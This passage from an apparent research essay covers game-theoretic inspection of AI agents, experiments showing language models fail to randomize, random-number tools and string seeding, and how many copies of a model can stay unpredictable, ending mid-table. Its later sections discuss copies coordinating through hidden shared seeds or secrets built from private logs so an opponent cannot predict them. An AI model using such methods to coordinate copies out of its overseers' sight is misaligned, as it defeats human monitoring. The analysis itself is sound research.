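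Alice can foresee that looking would lower her payoff by 2 and lead to a deal worth nothing, so she doesn't look. Bob then has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates at all, and she walks out, just as she did when inspection was impossible.

If Alice can foresee the robot's exact action, Bob can't reduce her share this way. She avoids the robot whenever it would defect, so a small chance of defection gains him nothing when she looks. If she sees only the probabilities, she has to accept or refuse the whole mixture, so Bob can raise the chance of defection until the mixture is barely acceptable to her.

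So Bob would be better off if his robot couldn't randomize. A robot that had to either always cooperate or always defect would reveal its action along with its policy, making the equilibrium worth 17.6 to Alice and 20 to Bob possible again. For a language model, that would mean fixing the sampling so that the same context always produces the same answer. Alice would also need to know the context in advance, because otherwise the model could use some detail of it, such as the time of day, in place of a coin flip.

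### When partial trust helps

Seeing the probabilities can be enough if Alice has a safer way to cooperate. In another version of the game, she also has the option of trusting the robot partly, for example by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partly.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
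| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust is worth 10c − 25(1 − c) = 35c − 25 to Alice. She prefers full trust when 120c − 100 is at least 35c − 25, which requires c to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. Below that rate she switches to partial trust. The paper gives 88.3 percent, and the fraction printed beside it is also wrong.

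Bob therefore has a reason not to make the robot less than 88.2 percent honest. At that threshold, Alice trusts it fully and he averages 29.4. If the robot were slightly less honest, she would choose partial trust and his average would fall to about 11.8. Alice averages 5.9 from a robot at the threshold, which is more than the cost of inspecting it.

But if Bob always submitted this robot, Alice would learn nothing by looking. In equilibrium, he sometimes submits a robot that always defects, and she sometimes looks and otherwise trusts partially without looking. Looking lowers her payoff by 2 but saves her 25 when the robot is the defecting one, so she breaks even on looking if Bob submits that robot 8 percent of the time. Bob is indifferent between the two robots if she looks about 31 percent of the time. Alice then averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Both do better than without inspection,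 though Alice gets much less than the 17.6 she would get by foreseeing exact actions in the simpler game.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works in a class of games with degrees of trust. Some cautious option must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, as partial trust does here (10 to 25, against 20 to 100). Bob must also gain enough from full trust to make it worth keeping. They prove a similar result for games in which the players must first agree on one of several projects and then trust each other. If Alice and Bob prefer different projects and Bob does badly enough when Alice walks out, inspection can help both because it lets her see which project his robot will choose.

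They also prove that if the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, letting her see its probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. They assume that the robot never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. In the game above, a robot that could recognize partial trust could defect whenever Alice chose it. Partial trust would then be useless to Alice, and Bob could lower the robot's cooperation rate under full trust to 83.3 percent again.

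This matters for language models because they respond to what is in their context. A model that reads a contract before acting can see how much protection the other side has asked for. The other side would have to hide its precautions from the copy to benefit from partial trust. The 2024 paper proves that telling when inspection helps is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for all large games, and probably none exists.

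### Opposed and overlapping interests

In a zero-sum game, inspection can't help the player being inspected. The rock-paper-scissors robot, for example, loses every round to an opponent who can foresee its draw. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that a player with the option to foresee the other's action never does worse than the value of the game, and the other player never does better.

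Inspection can hurt the inspector when interests overlap. In Conitzer's game, the leader gained by showing that it would play Down, and the follower would have lost nothing if the leader had used a pure strategy. With slightly different payoffs, the follower loses even then. The 2023 paper gives a game in which the inspector gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when neither can look. If the inspector can look for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the other player chooses an action it would otherwise avoid, because it knows the inspector will see it and adapt. The inspector then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

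Too much foresight sometimes hurts both players. In another example from the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob can start a company that will earn each of them 100. Bob will then protect his share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she has no reason to try. If she could foresee the exact password, she would steal the money, and Bob, knowing this, would refuse to start the company. If she could see only his probabilities, he could choose the password at random and the company could go ahead. The 2024 paper builds on this idea to show that some games gain an equilibrium that is better for both players when one can see the other's probabilities, but not when one can see the other's exact action.

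Predictability is therefore a weakness when the players' interests are opposed and the player departs from its minimax strategy or cannot keep its random draw private. It can help when both sides would gain from a deal that fails only because one of them can't be trusted, provided that inspection reveals enough to make dishonesty unprofitable. The program inspected must also be the one the player actually uses. As the 2023 paper notes, Bob could show Alice a false program or change the real one afterwards. With copies of a language model, he could show her the true weights and then run the copy with different instructions.

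A company cannot always choose who inspects its AI. If it publishes the weights and system prompt of its negotiating agent so that honest customers can check them, dishonest customers can use the same files to practice negotiating against a copy.

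## Whether a language model can randomize

An AI that needs to be unpredictable has to work out how often to take each action, and then take each one that often. The airport program ARMOR does both with ordinary code. A language model choosing which of two roads to guard could fail at either step. It might choose each road half the time when the main road needs guarding three quarters of the time, or it might work out the right odds and then send every patrol to the main road.

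Researchers have tested separately whether a model can act on given probabilities and whether it can choose the right ones. In the first kind of test, they state the probabilities in the prompt and count the answers over many fresh conversations. In the second, they describe a game, and the model must work out the probabilities and play.

### How a model that samples can repeat itself

Sampling makes a model's choices vary only if the network spreads its probability over several options. The network gives each token a score, and at a temperature of 1 the odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference between their scores. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured differences from 3.75 to more than 16 in OpenAI's gpt-4o when the prompt asked for a choice with stated probabilities. A difference of 14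 means odds of about 1.2 million to one, whereas a 70/30 split needs a difference of 0.85.

Sampling divides the difference between the two options' logits by the temperature, so reducing it from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the less likely option would come up only about once in 1,100 tries.

A model that reasons before answering has more room to vary, since it samples hundreds or thousands of tokens first. But if every line of reasoning ends at the same option, the model's answer will not vary. Foster found that reasoning can make choices more alike. Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model, missed stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and by 18.4 when it reasoned first.

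### Asking for "1" 49 percent of the time

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 45 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 conversations. Even at 49 percent, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and above 50 percent they switched to "1". Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference.

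When asked to choose evenly between two words, Gemini also chose "sun" more often than "moon" and "human" more often than "alien". But when the prompt gave the more frequently chosen word a probability of 49 percent, Gemini never chose it.

A model can therefore get little protection from working out the right mixture. If the safe plan in some game is to choose one action 60 percent of the time, an opponent can compute that too and bet that the model will take that action every time. The opponent can do this without a copy of the model, as long as it knows that models behave this way.

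The same thing happened in a more realistic task. Yang and Zhang told five models that a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and that 1,000 earlier fragments had come from gene A and 1,500 from gene B. The models correctly reasoned that they should answer "A" 40 percent of the time, but they answered "B" almost every time.

Foster's test of stated probabilities used newer models, three of them open-weight (Qwen3.8, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). He gave each model two letters and asked it to choose one of them with a stated probability between 1 and 99 percent, and otherwise choose the other. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter in all 960 of their answers, and Qwen3.8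 and Gemma 4 did so in all 3,840 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 answers, compared with the roughly 166 expected from the stated probabilities.

The average error was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. Always choosing the more likely letter would alone produce an average error of 15.4 points across Foster's nine probabilities, so this habit accounts for most of the error.

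Raising the temperature made some models' choices vary more than others'. When Foster raised it from 0.25 to 1.5 for Gemma 4's immediate answers in a game, the share of answers giving the less common action rose only from 1.5 to 6.9 percent. Qwen3.8's choices varied much more, but higher temperatures push choices toward an even split whether or not an even split is right. They also garble the output, and at a temperature of 2, 13 percent of Gemma 4's answers in the game were unusable.

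Models also struggle to pick at random. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of 200 attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of attempts. It called a coin flip heads 85 percent of the time.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 choices between equivalent options, with reasoning turned off. They scored randomness from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (an even spread). On English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. With two options, a score of 0.11 means picking the same one about 98.5 percent of the time, and 0.78 means a split of about 77 to 23. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 in Chinese, so a developer who tested it only in English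 would have greatly underestimated how predictable it was for Chinese users.

### When the model can see its own past choices

A model that can see its earlier choices could try to correct an imbalance in them. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, each with a 49 percent probability of being "1". The first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". The overall share of "1"s was about right, but both answers were predictable.

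Foster had models make ten choices in a row with a record of their earlier choices. When each letter should have come up half the time, five of the six models reached shares between 49 and 55 percent, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices. If a player in matching pennies switches 90 percent of the time, an opponent who always bets on a switch would win an average of 0.8 of the stake per round.

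Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, though a fair coin would give an even split in only about 12. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. An opponent who had seen that letter three times could be almost certain it wouldn't come up again in that sequence. Giving a copy a record of its moves can therefore correct its overall frequencies without making it hard to predict.

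### Where the habit comes from

The models in these experiments could usually state the probabilities they failed to follow. Jang and colleagues compared the choices gpt-4o made one at a time with the distributions it wrote out when asked. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the intended and actual share of either one. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The average error was at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one choice at a time, and 0.03 when the prompt asked for the whole distribution.

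Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. In three families of small open-weight models, this further training made sampling less accurate.

| Model family | Average error, base model | Average error after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed when they had five options with unequal probabilities. But in OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, the error rose at each stage after the base model, from 0.24 to 0.44. A version of Qwen2.5 with a lot of extra training on code, but no instruction training, did about as well as its base model.

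Jang and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in how training rewards answers. If it rewards each answer separately, a model gets the most reward by giving the best answer every time, even when the task calls for a mixture. They propose rewarding groups of answers for matching the requested distribution, but did not test this. Their comparison covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (weights), so it doesn't show how large the effect is in bigger ones.

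Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked inside a network for the cause of a different failure. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Three larger models always cooperated when they answered immediately, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected. Most of the smallest model's layers favored defection, but its preference for cooperation rose sharply to 95 percent in one of the last layers before falling to 39 percent in the final layer. Adjusting the network's activity along a single direction could push its choice either way.

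The larger models no longer always cooperated when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. So the wording of a choice can shape a model's probabilities before sampling. The study didn't identify a similar mechanism in matching pennies, so it doesn't explain why models fail to randomize there.

It did test how they play that game. Answering immediately in each of 50 rounds, Llama-3-8B drifted toward one action. The larger models came close to an even split, but they did so by alternating between the actions. In some runs at temperature zero, both players chose each action exactly half the time, yet one player won every round.

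### Choosing a strategy in matching pennies

For the harder task of finding the right probabilities, Foster used a version of matching pennies in which the obvious move is not the safe one. Row tries to match and Column tries to mismatch. Payoffs are multiples of a base prize u, with Row's listed first. Row's prize for matching on the top left is 8u here, and Foster also used versions with 2u and 4u.

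| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8u, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

If Row plays Top with probability t, Column averages (2 − t)u from Left and (1 + t)u from Right. Both equal 1.5u when t is one half. Row should play Top half the time however large its big prize is, because the prize doesn't affect Column's payoffs. Column should play Left only one time in eight, because if it played Left more often, Row could profit by going for the big prize every time.

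Without a random number tool, all six models chose Top, the option with the big prize, in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies after reasoning. If Row plays Top 97 percent of the time, a Column player who always chooses Right averages 0.97 × 2u + 0.03 × u = 1.97u, which is 31 percent more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.5u. Row then averages only 1.03u, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium.

When the big prize was only 2u, the game was symmetrical, and the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed the two actions in both orders, so each model chose Top about half the time as Row. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted all 1,440 of Gemma 4's replies, because it picked the first action every time.

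Foster read 68 of the replies in which the big prize was 4u or 8u. In all their sampled replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

This mistake is easy to make because both actions earn the model the same on average when the opponent plays its equilibrium mixture, so picking either one seems fine. The model then breaks the tie with a rule, such as choosing the action with the larger equilibrium weight or the larger combined payoff. Someone with a copy of the model can run the same reasoning and see which action it favors.

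In one case, the tie-breakers produced a mixture close to equilibrium. As Column, with the big prize at 8u, Haiku chose Left in 16.7 percent of replies and Gemma 4 in 14.7 percent, compared with 12.5 percent in equilibrium. Replies that chose Left cited combined earnings, and most of those that chose Right cited its larger equilibrium weight, so the choice depended on which argument a run settled on. Gemini never chose Left in 720 replies with the big prize at 4u or 8u.

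Models can also try to outguess the opponent. Yang and Zhang describe a game in which a startup and an established rival each choose a luxury or an affordable product, and the rival wants to drive the startup out of business. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if they choose the same. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that affordable was the tempting choice, that the rival would expect it, and that luxury was therefore better.

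If the rival wants to keep the startup's payoff low, the startup's safe plan is to choose luxury 60 percent of the time, which guarantees it an average of $6 million. Gemini's choice would earn $10 million against a rival who stopped reasoning one step earlier, but nothing against a rival who had run a copy of Gemini and seen what it chose.

### Giving the model random numbers

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the prompt, Foster told them they could use the tool but not how to use it, and left the final choice to them.

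This almost solved the problem of following stated probabilities. The models used the tool for nearly every decision and usually chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce with that many answers.

The results were much less even in the game, where nobody had told the models to randomize. The table shows how often each model used the tool when the big prize was 4u or 8u, how often it chose Top as Row when the prize was 8u, and how much more than the equilibrium payoff an informed opponent could earn. The opponent's gains are averages over both roles and all prize sizes.

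| Model | Used the tool | Top, without tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, without tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
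| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of decisions when the big prize was 2u, but hardly ever when it was larger. Gemini always used it at 2u, but only 38 percent of the time at 8u. Both models drew a number when the options looked equal and did so less often when one prize looked attractive, which is when an opponent would most expect them to choose it. Nemotron nearly always drew a number, but as Column it chose Left in 31 percent of replies when the big prize was 8u, far above the correct 12.5 percent.

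With the tool available, an opponent could still gain between 4 and 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Foster couldn't distinguish the gains against Haiku and Luna from zero, but this doesn't show that the two models were safe, because he had only a quarter as many replies per prompt from the commercial models, and his estimate for Luna is almost the same as for Qwen3.8.

To calculate the gains, Foster used half the model's replies to choose the opponent's best action for each prompt, then tested that action on the other half. For the commercial models, the first half was only five replies, which any customer could collect in a few minutes. Against models without the tool, five replies were enough for the opponent to earn 16 to 26 percent more than in equilibrium.

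Foster recommends giving the model the tool and, when the probabilities are known, telling it which ones to use. In a patrol problem, for example, a separate program could compute the probabilities, and the model would only have to follow them.

Foster's tool generated its numbers from a stored starting value, or seed, so that others could check his results. He never showed the seed to the models. An opponent who obtained the seed of such a tool could predict every draw.

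### Building randomness out of text

A model can also produce usable random numbers without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instructed models to write a random string of characters and then use it to make their choice. Many models added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after division. For a 30 percent chance of heads, a model could divide the sum by 10 and answer "heads" if the remainder was 0, 1 or 2.

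This works even if the characters aren't very random. Suppose each one independently has a 90 percent chance of having an even code, and the model answers "heads" when the total is even. With n characters, the probability of heads is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. That is 90 percent with one character, about 55.4 percent with ten and about 50.6 percent with twenty. Real strings have patterns, so their characters aren't independent. Misaki and Akiba prove that a more elaborate calculation also works for such strings, provided no character is too predictable from the ones before it.

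The tests covered five models and choices with two, three and nine options. When asked to choose heads 30 percent of the time, gpt-4o got exactly the score it would get by answering "tails" in all 1,000 attempts. String seeding cut its error by 92 percent on the paper's measure, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did about as well with the method as a conventional random number generator. The error increased in only one case, QwQ-32B on a fair coin, where it was already small and the increase could have been due to chance.

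Jang and colleagues had less success when they led gpt-4o through a sampling procedure step by step. The average error was 0.48, hardly better than the 0.52 from a plain request. The improvement was probably small because the procedure relied on the model to produce a random number, and the model kept producing the same few. A long string combines many small variations, so it depends less on any one of them. Neither group compared the two methods directly.

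Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. Each match lasted 100 games, with a win scoring 1 and a loss scoring -1. The programs could see every earlier move, while the model could not. With string seeding, the model's average score was close to zero, the expected score for uniformly random play. It did worse when it was just told to choose at random, and it lost consistently when it was free to choose as it liked.

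A score near zero rules out a large weakness but not a small one. If the model played one match against each program, it played 1,000 games, enough to detect an average loss of about 0.05 per game but not much less. The programs also had to learn during the match, while an opponent with the model's weights could search thousands of strings in advance for any bias that remained after the calculation.

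The method still depends on the sampling step. At temperature zero, if the calculations always come out the same, copies given the same context would write the same "random" string, and an opponent who ran one copy could learn the answer the others would give. The method also needs a reasonably capable model. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and that a model sometimes takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character.

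Another approach is to vary the prompt. Jang and colleagues varied the order and wording of survey questions and cut the error against real human answers by 21 percent. Misaki and Akiba found that paraphrasing the prompt and shuffling the options worked well when the options should be equally likely, but not when the probabilities were unequal. In both cases the variation came from code outside the model, which could just as easily have picked the action at random.

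### Knowing when to randomize

Even if code can supply the random draw, the model has to recognize that it needs one. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025) tested this with a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before each round, the software privately suggested a random horse to each player, so a model could randomize by accepting the suggestion.

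Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent. The two weaker ones mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt explained that random choice was an equilibrium. The three stronger ones followed them much more often after that explanation, especially against each other. When the prompt included the story and encouraged clever tactics, even strong models sometimes went back to fixed plans. OpenAI's o4-mini first gave random play as its guess for the equilibrium, then said the best strategy might be more complicated.

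Playing without randomizing can be reasonable. The stronger models also stopped playing randomly against weaker opponents, whose habits they could exploit, and they won more tournaments.

### What the experiments leave out

Foster's game prompt described a one-time decision against a stranger, and he started a new conversation for every reply. Under those conditions, no opponent could have learned the model's habits, so it may have had no apparent reason to randomize. Telling the model that its opponent had studied thousands of earlier replies might change its behavior. Some of the models may also have recognized the game. In 13 percent of the Gemini game replies Foster searched, the reasoning named Goeree or Holt, the economists whose 2001 experiment he was adapting.

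The stakes were also imaginary, since no one received any money. Raising the base prize tenfold changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points, but that is weak evidence of how a model would act if it believed a mistake could cause real damage.

None of Foster's six models was a developer's flagship. Some other experiments used larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those models are now more than a year old. Yang's results suggest that more capable models might be better at recognizing when to draw a random number. But better reasoning alone may not be enough, since Foster's models often found the equilibrium and didn't play it.

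The tests also covered short choices with a few listed options. An AI agent that works for hours makes many decisions that nobody has listed, such as which file to open first or when to check for intruders. It could use a random number for any of them, but it would have to notice that an opponent might care and work out suitable odds. Yang and Zhang report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right distribution when asked to generate answers with a program, though they don't show the data. They similarly warn that a model may not see where a complicated task calls for such a program.

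All of these models had their developers' ordinary training. A developer could instead reward a model for being hard to exploit, or train it to call a random number generator whenever an opponent might be trying to predict it. The failures in these experiments are therefore evidence about how developers have trained models so far, and a language model with access to random numbers might do better with different training.

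## Whether many copies can stay unpredictable as a group

An opponent who holds one copy of an AI can use it to test what the others would do in a given situation. But that copy doesn't contain the random numbers that other machines will generate later, the documents and conversations in other copies' contexts, or any secret the others received after the opponent obtained the copy. Each of these can make a group's actions hard to predict. How well they protect the group depends partly on whether its members need to act together.

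### A hundred copies and two routes

Suppose 100 copies each steer a vehicle toward the same destination by one of two routes, and the opponent can block one route. The opponent knows the copies' policy but can't predict their random draws.

If each of the 100 copies tosses its own fair coin (an independent draw), about half take each route, and on average 50 get through whichever route the opponent blocks. If all the copies act on one coin toss (a shared draw), the average is still 50, but either all 100 get through or none do.

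But the group may need a minimum number of copies to arrive. With independent draws, between 40 and 60 get through about 96 percent of the time, so a group that needs 60 will nearly always fail. The table also includes a fixed split, in which copies with even serial numbers always go left and the rest go right.

| Vehicles needed | Independent draws | Shared draw | Fixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
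| 40 | 98.2% | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 54.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 2.8% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 50% | 0% |

If 50 are enough, the group doesn't need to be unpredictable, because the opponent will stop only half the vehicles even if the group publishes the fixed split. If it needs 60, no plan can succeed more than half the time against a competent opponent. At most one route can carry 60 vehicles, and an opponent who picks a route at random will block that one half the time. A shared draw succeeds half the time, so it reaches this limit. The group could also send 60 vehicles by the route drawn and 40 by the other, which has the same chance of success but still gets 40 vehicles through when the plan fails.

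These figures assume fair draws. If each copy chose the left route 97 percent of the time, about as strongly as the models in Foster's game favored the big prize, the opponent would block that route and only three vehicles would get through on average.

If the copies share one random draw, each must learn the result, either from a message or from a secret they all already hold. An opponent who intercepts the message or extracts the secret from a captured copy can stop all 100 vehicles. If each copy draws independently, an opponent who captures one learns only that copy's route.

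### What a team loses without a shared draw

Game theorists study this problem as a contest between an opponent and a team whose members all receive the same payoff. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, consider teams whose members can agree on their probabilities in advance but must each choose their action by a separate random draw. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measure the "defensive gap", which is how much such a team loses compared with one that shares a random source hidden from the opponent.

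They illustrate it with a version of matching pennies for two teams. Every member of each team shows heads or tails. If both teams are unanimous, the ordinary rules of matching pennies apply. If only one is unanimous, it wins, and if neither is, the round is a tie.

A team with a secret shared coin breaks even. Suppose instead that each of its k members tosses a separate fair coin, and the other team, knowing this, always shows heads. The first team wins only if all its coins land on the side that beats heads, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. It loses an average of 1 − 2/2ᵏ of the stake per round, or half the stake with two members and 99.8 percent with ten. No other set of separate probabilities does better. Schulman and Vazirani also prove that when each member has two actions and a coordinated team would break even, a team whose members draw separately can keep its average loss to at most this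 fraction of the largest possible payoff.

In most games, teams that can't coordinate lose much less than they would in the worst case. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) generated 100 games of each size, with random payoffs between 0 and 1, and compared teams that had a shared draw with teams that didn't. In games with two teammates and many actions, the shared draw increased the team's earnings by only about 15 percent. The advantage grew with the size of the team but was still small with four members, the most they tried. In the worst case, a team of four with 30 actions each could earn 27,000 times as much with a shared draw as without one.

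A random game seldom requires everyone to do the same thing, though the 60-vehicle problem does, and so does an attack that needs most of its force in one place. Independent draws would usually be enough for copies that sell insurance or answer customers' questions.

Messages sent during a game can help a team more than a secret agreed in advance. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) compares teams that can talk during the game, teams that only receive a shared signal before it, and teams with neither. In theory, each does at least as well as the next. Adding a teammate who sees what the opponent has done can help a team that talks, but not one that has only the earlier signal. In the route problem, one copy that saw the roadblock could tell all the others to take the other route, but only if they could still receive its messages.

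### Randomness that the weights do not contain

Many processors have a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. An opponent can't reproduce that noise by copying an AI's weights. If a copy uses a tool to draw random numbers from such a circuit, the opponent can learn the probabilities by rehearsing with another copy but can't predict the result of a draw.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that in any zero-sum game where the players need to randomize, the number of random bits they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In matching pennies, for example, each player needs 1,000 fair bits to play 1,000 rounds.

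In practice, a program called a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the seed. This relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Hubáček and colleagues show that if this assumption were false, an opponent could efficiently reconstruct enough of the player's limited randomness from past play to gain an advantage.

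Copies that share a seed and agree on which round it is can also compute the same draw without exchanging messages.

Sometimes the opponent can see part of a random source. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) prove in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* that, over a long zero-sum game, the value of such a source to the player using it depends only on how uncertain the opponent still is about it. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome.

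Suppose a player of matching pennies receives one random bit per round, and the opponent can guess each bit correctly 90 percent of the time. If the player acts on each bit directly, it loses an average of 0.8 per round. But the opponent still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per round. With a suitable calculation, the player can turn many of these bits into fewer bits that the opponent knows almost nothing about, without needing to know which ones the opponent guessed correctly. The player can then play unpredictably in 47 percent of rounds, and even if it loses all the remaining rounds, its average loss falls to 0.53 per round.

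### Different contexts and memories

Working copies can also get randomness from their contexts. A copy that has spent an hour on a customer's accounts might act differently from a fresh one, and an opponent who has never seen those accounts can't rehearse that exact situation. But Valizadeh and Gohari's result implies that a context is useful only to the extent that the opponent can't foresee it, so the time of day or a published price wouldn't help.

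The differences also have to affect the choice. If a copy takes the left route whatever the accounts contain, keeping them secret doesn't protect it. Even differences that do affect the choice may not produce the right odds. If a thousand copies each read an unrelated document, they might split evenly between two routes, or 900 of them might go left.

Copies that work together might build a shared secret from their common history. Valizadeh and Gohari extend work by Gossner and Tomala on a team whose members see one another's actions exactly, while the opponent sees them imperfectly. The members take some actions at random, and each then computes the same string of bits from the record of their actions. With the right calculation, the string is almost independent of anything the opponent saw, so the team can use it to coordinate their random choices in later rounds. Gossner and Tomala assumed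 that the members also know what the opponent saw, but Valizadeh and Gohari show that this isn't necessary.

Copies on a private network could use their logs in this way if the logs were identical, since a single differing character could give them different strings. They would also need a good source of private randomness, because the team in the proof creates its secret from members' random actions. An opponent who captured one copy with its full memory could compute the same string, so the secret is no safer than one distributed to the copies.

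### Kerckhoffs's principle

Armies had a similar problem long before computers, because every unit that could read secret orders carried the means of reading them. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. It should be short enough to remember without notes, and the correspondents should be able to change it whenever they like.

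Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, code dictionaries and machines an army used to write messages. He argued that if too many people held a system that required secrecy, every engagement involving one of them could compromise it. He thought this was reason enough for armies not to use code dictionaries.

An AI's weights have the same drawback as a code dictionary, because every machine that runs a copy has them and replacing them means retraining the model. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the owner should assume that the opponent has the weights and put the secret somewhere else, such as in a random seed created after training and delivered separately. The opponent can run its own copy with any seed, but it won't know which seed the others are using, so it may not be able to predict their actions. A secret in the weights wouldn't give this protection, and neither would one in a system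 prompt that customers could persuade the model to repeat. It would be safer to keep the seed in a separate program that gives the model only the current draw.

A key hides the draw but not the policy, so it doesn't protect copies that nearly always take the route that looks better.

Kerckhoffs thought an army must be able to change its key, but that it should not count on doing so to limit the damage during the upheavals of a long campaign. He also pointed out that an enemy who had broken one message could immediately read every other message in the same key. Similarly, if copies share a seed, one captured copy could reveal every future draw until the owner replaces the seed.

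In the route problem, if the opponent has a 1 percent chance of capturing each of the 100 copies before the journey, it has a 63 percent chance of capturing at least one and learning the shared draw. Ignoring the loss of the captured vehicles, the group's chance of getting 60 through falls from 50 percent to about 18 percent, still far better than the 2.8 percent from independent draws. If each copy had a 3 percent chance of capture, the shared draw would succeed only 2.4 percent of the time, and independent draws would be slightly better.

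The owner could compromise by dividing the copies into ten groups of ten, each with its own seed. At least six groups would have to pick the open route.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting 60 through | After the opponent learns one copy's seed |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all 100 copies | 50% | 0% |
| Ten seeds, one for each group of ten | 37.7% | 25.4% |

With ten seeds, the opponent's best reply after a capture is to block the route that the captured copy's group will take. The other nine groups are still unpredictable. The owner loses some coordination, but a single capture does much less damage, and the owner doesn't have to replace any seed during the operation.

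### Agreeing without a secret

Copies of one model might seem able to coordinate without any of this, because they work the same way. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and people can match a partner's answer, or choose a different one, without communicating.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and tested 16 language models in November 2025. They used 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a color or a positive number. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a $1 bonus by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third by giving a different one. The researchers put each question to each model 50 times under each of the three conditions, in separate conversations, for a total of 28,800 answers. They told the models about a reward for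 matching or differing but didn't pay it.

The table shows the agreement rate, which is the chance that two answers to the same question match.

| Who is answering | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
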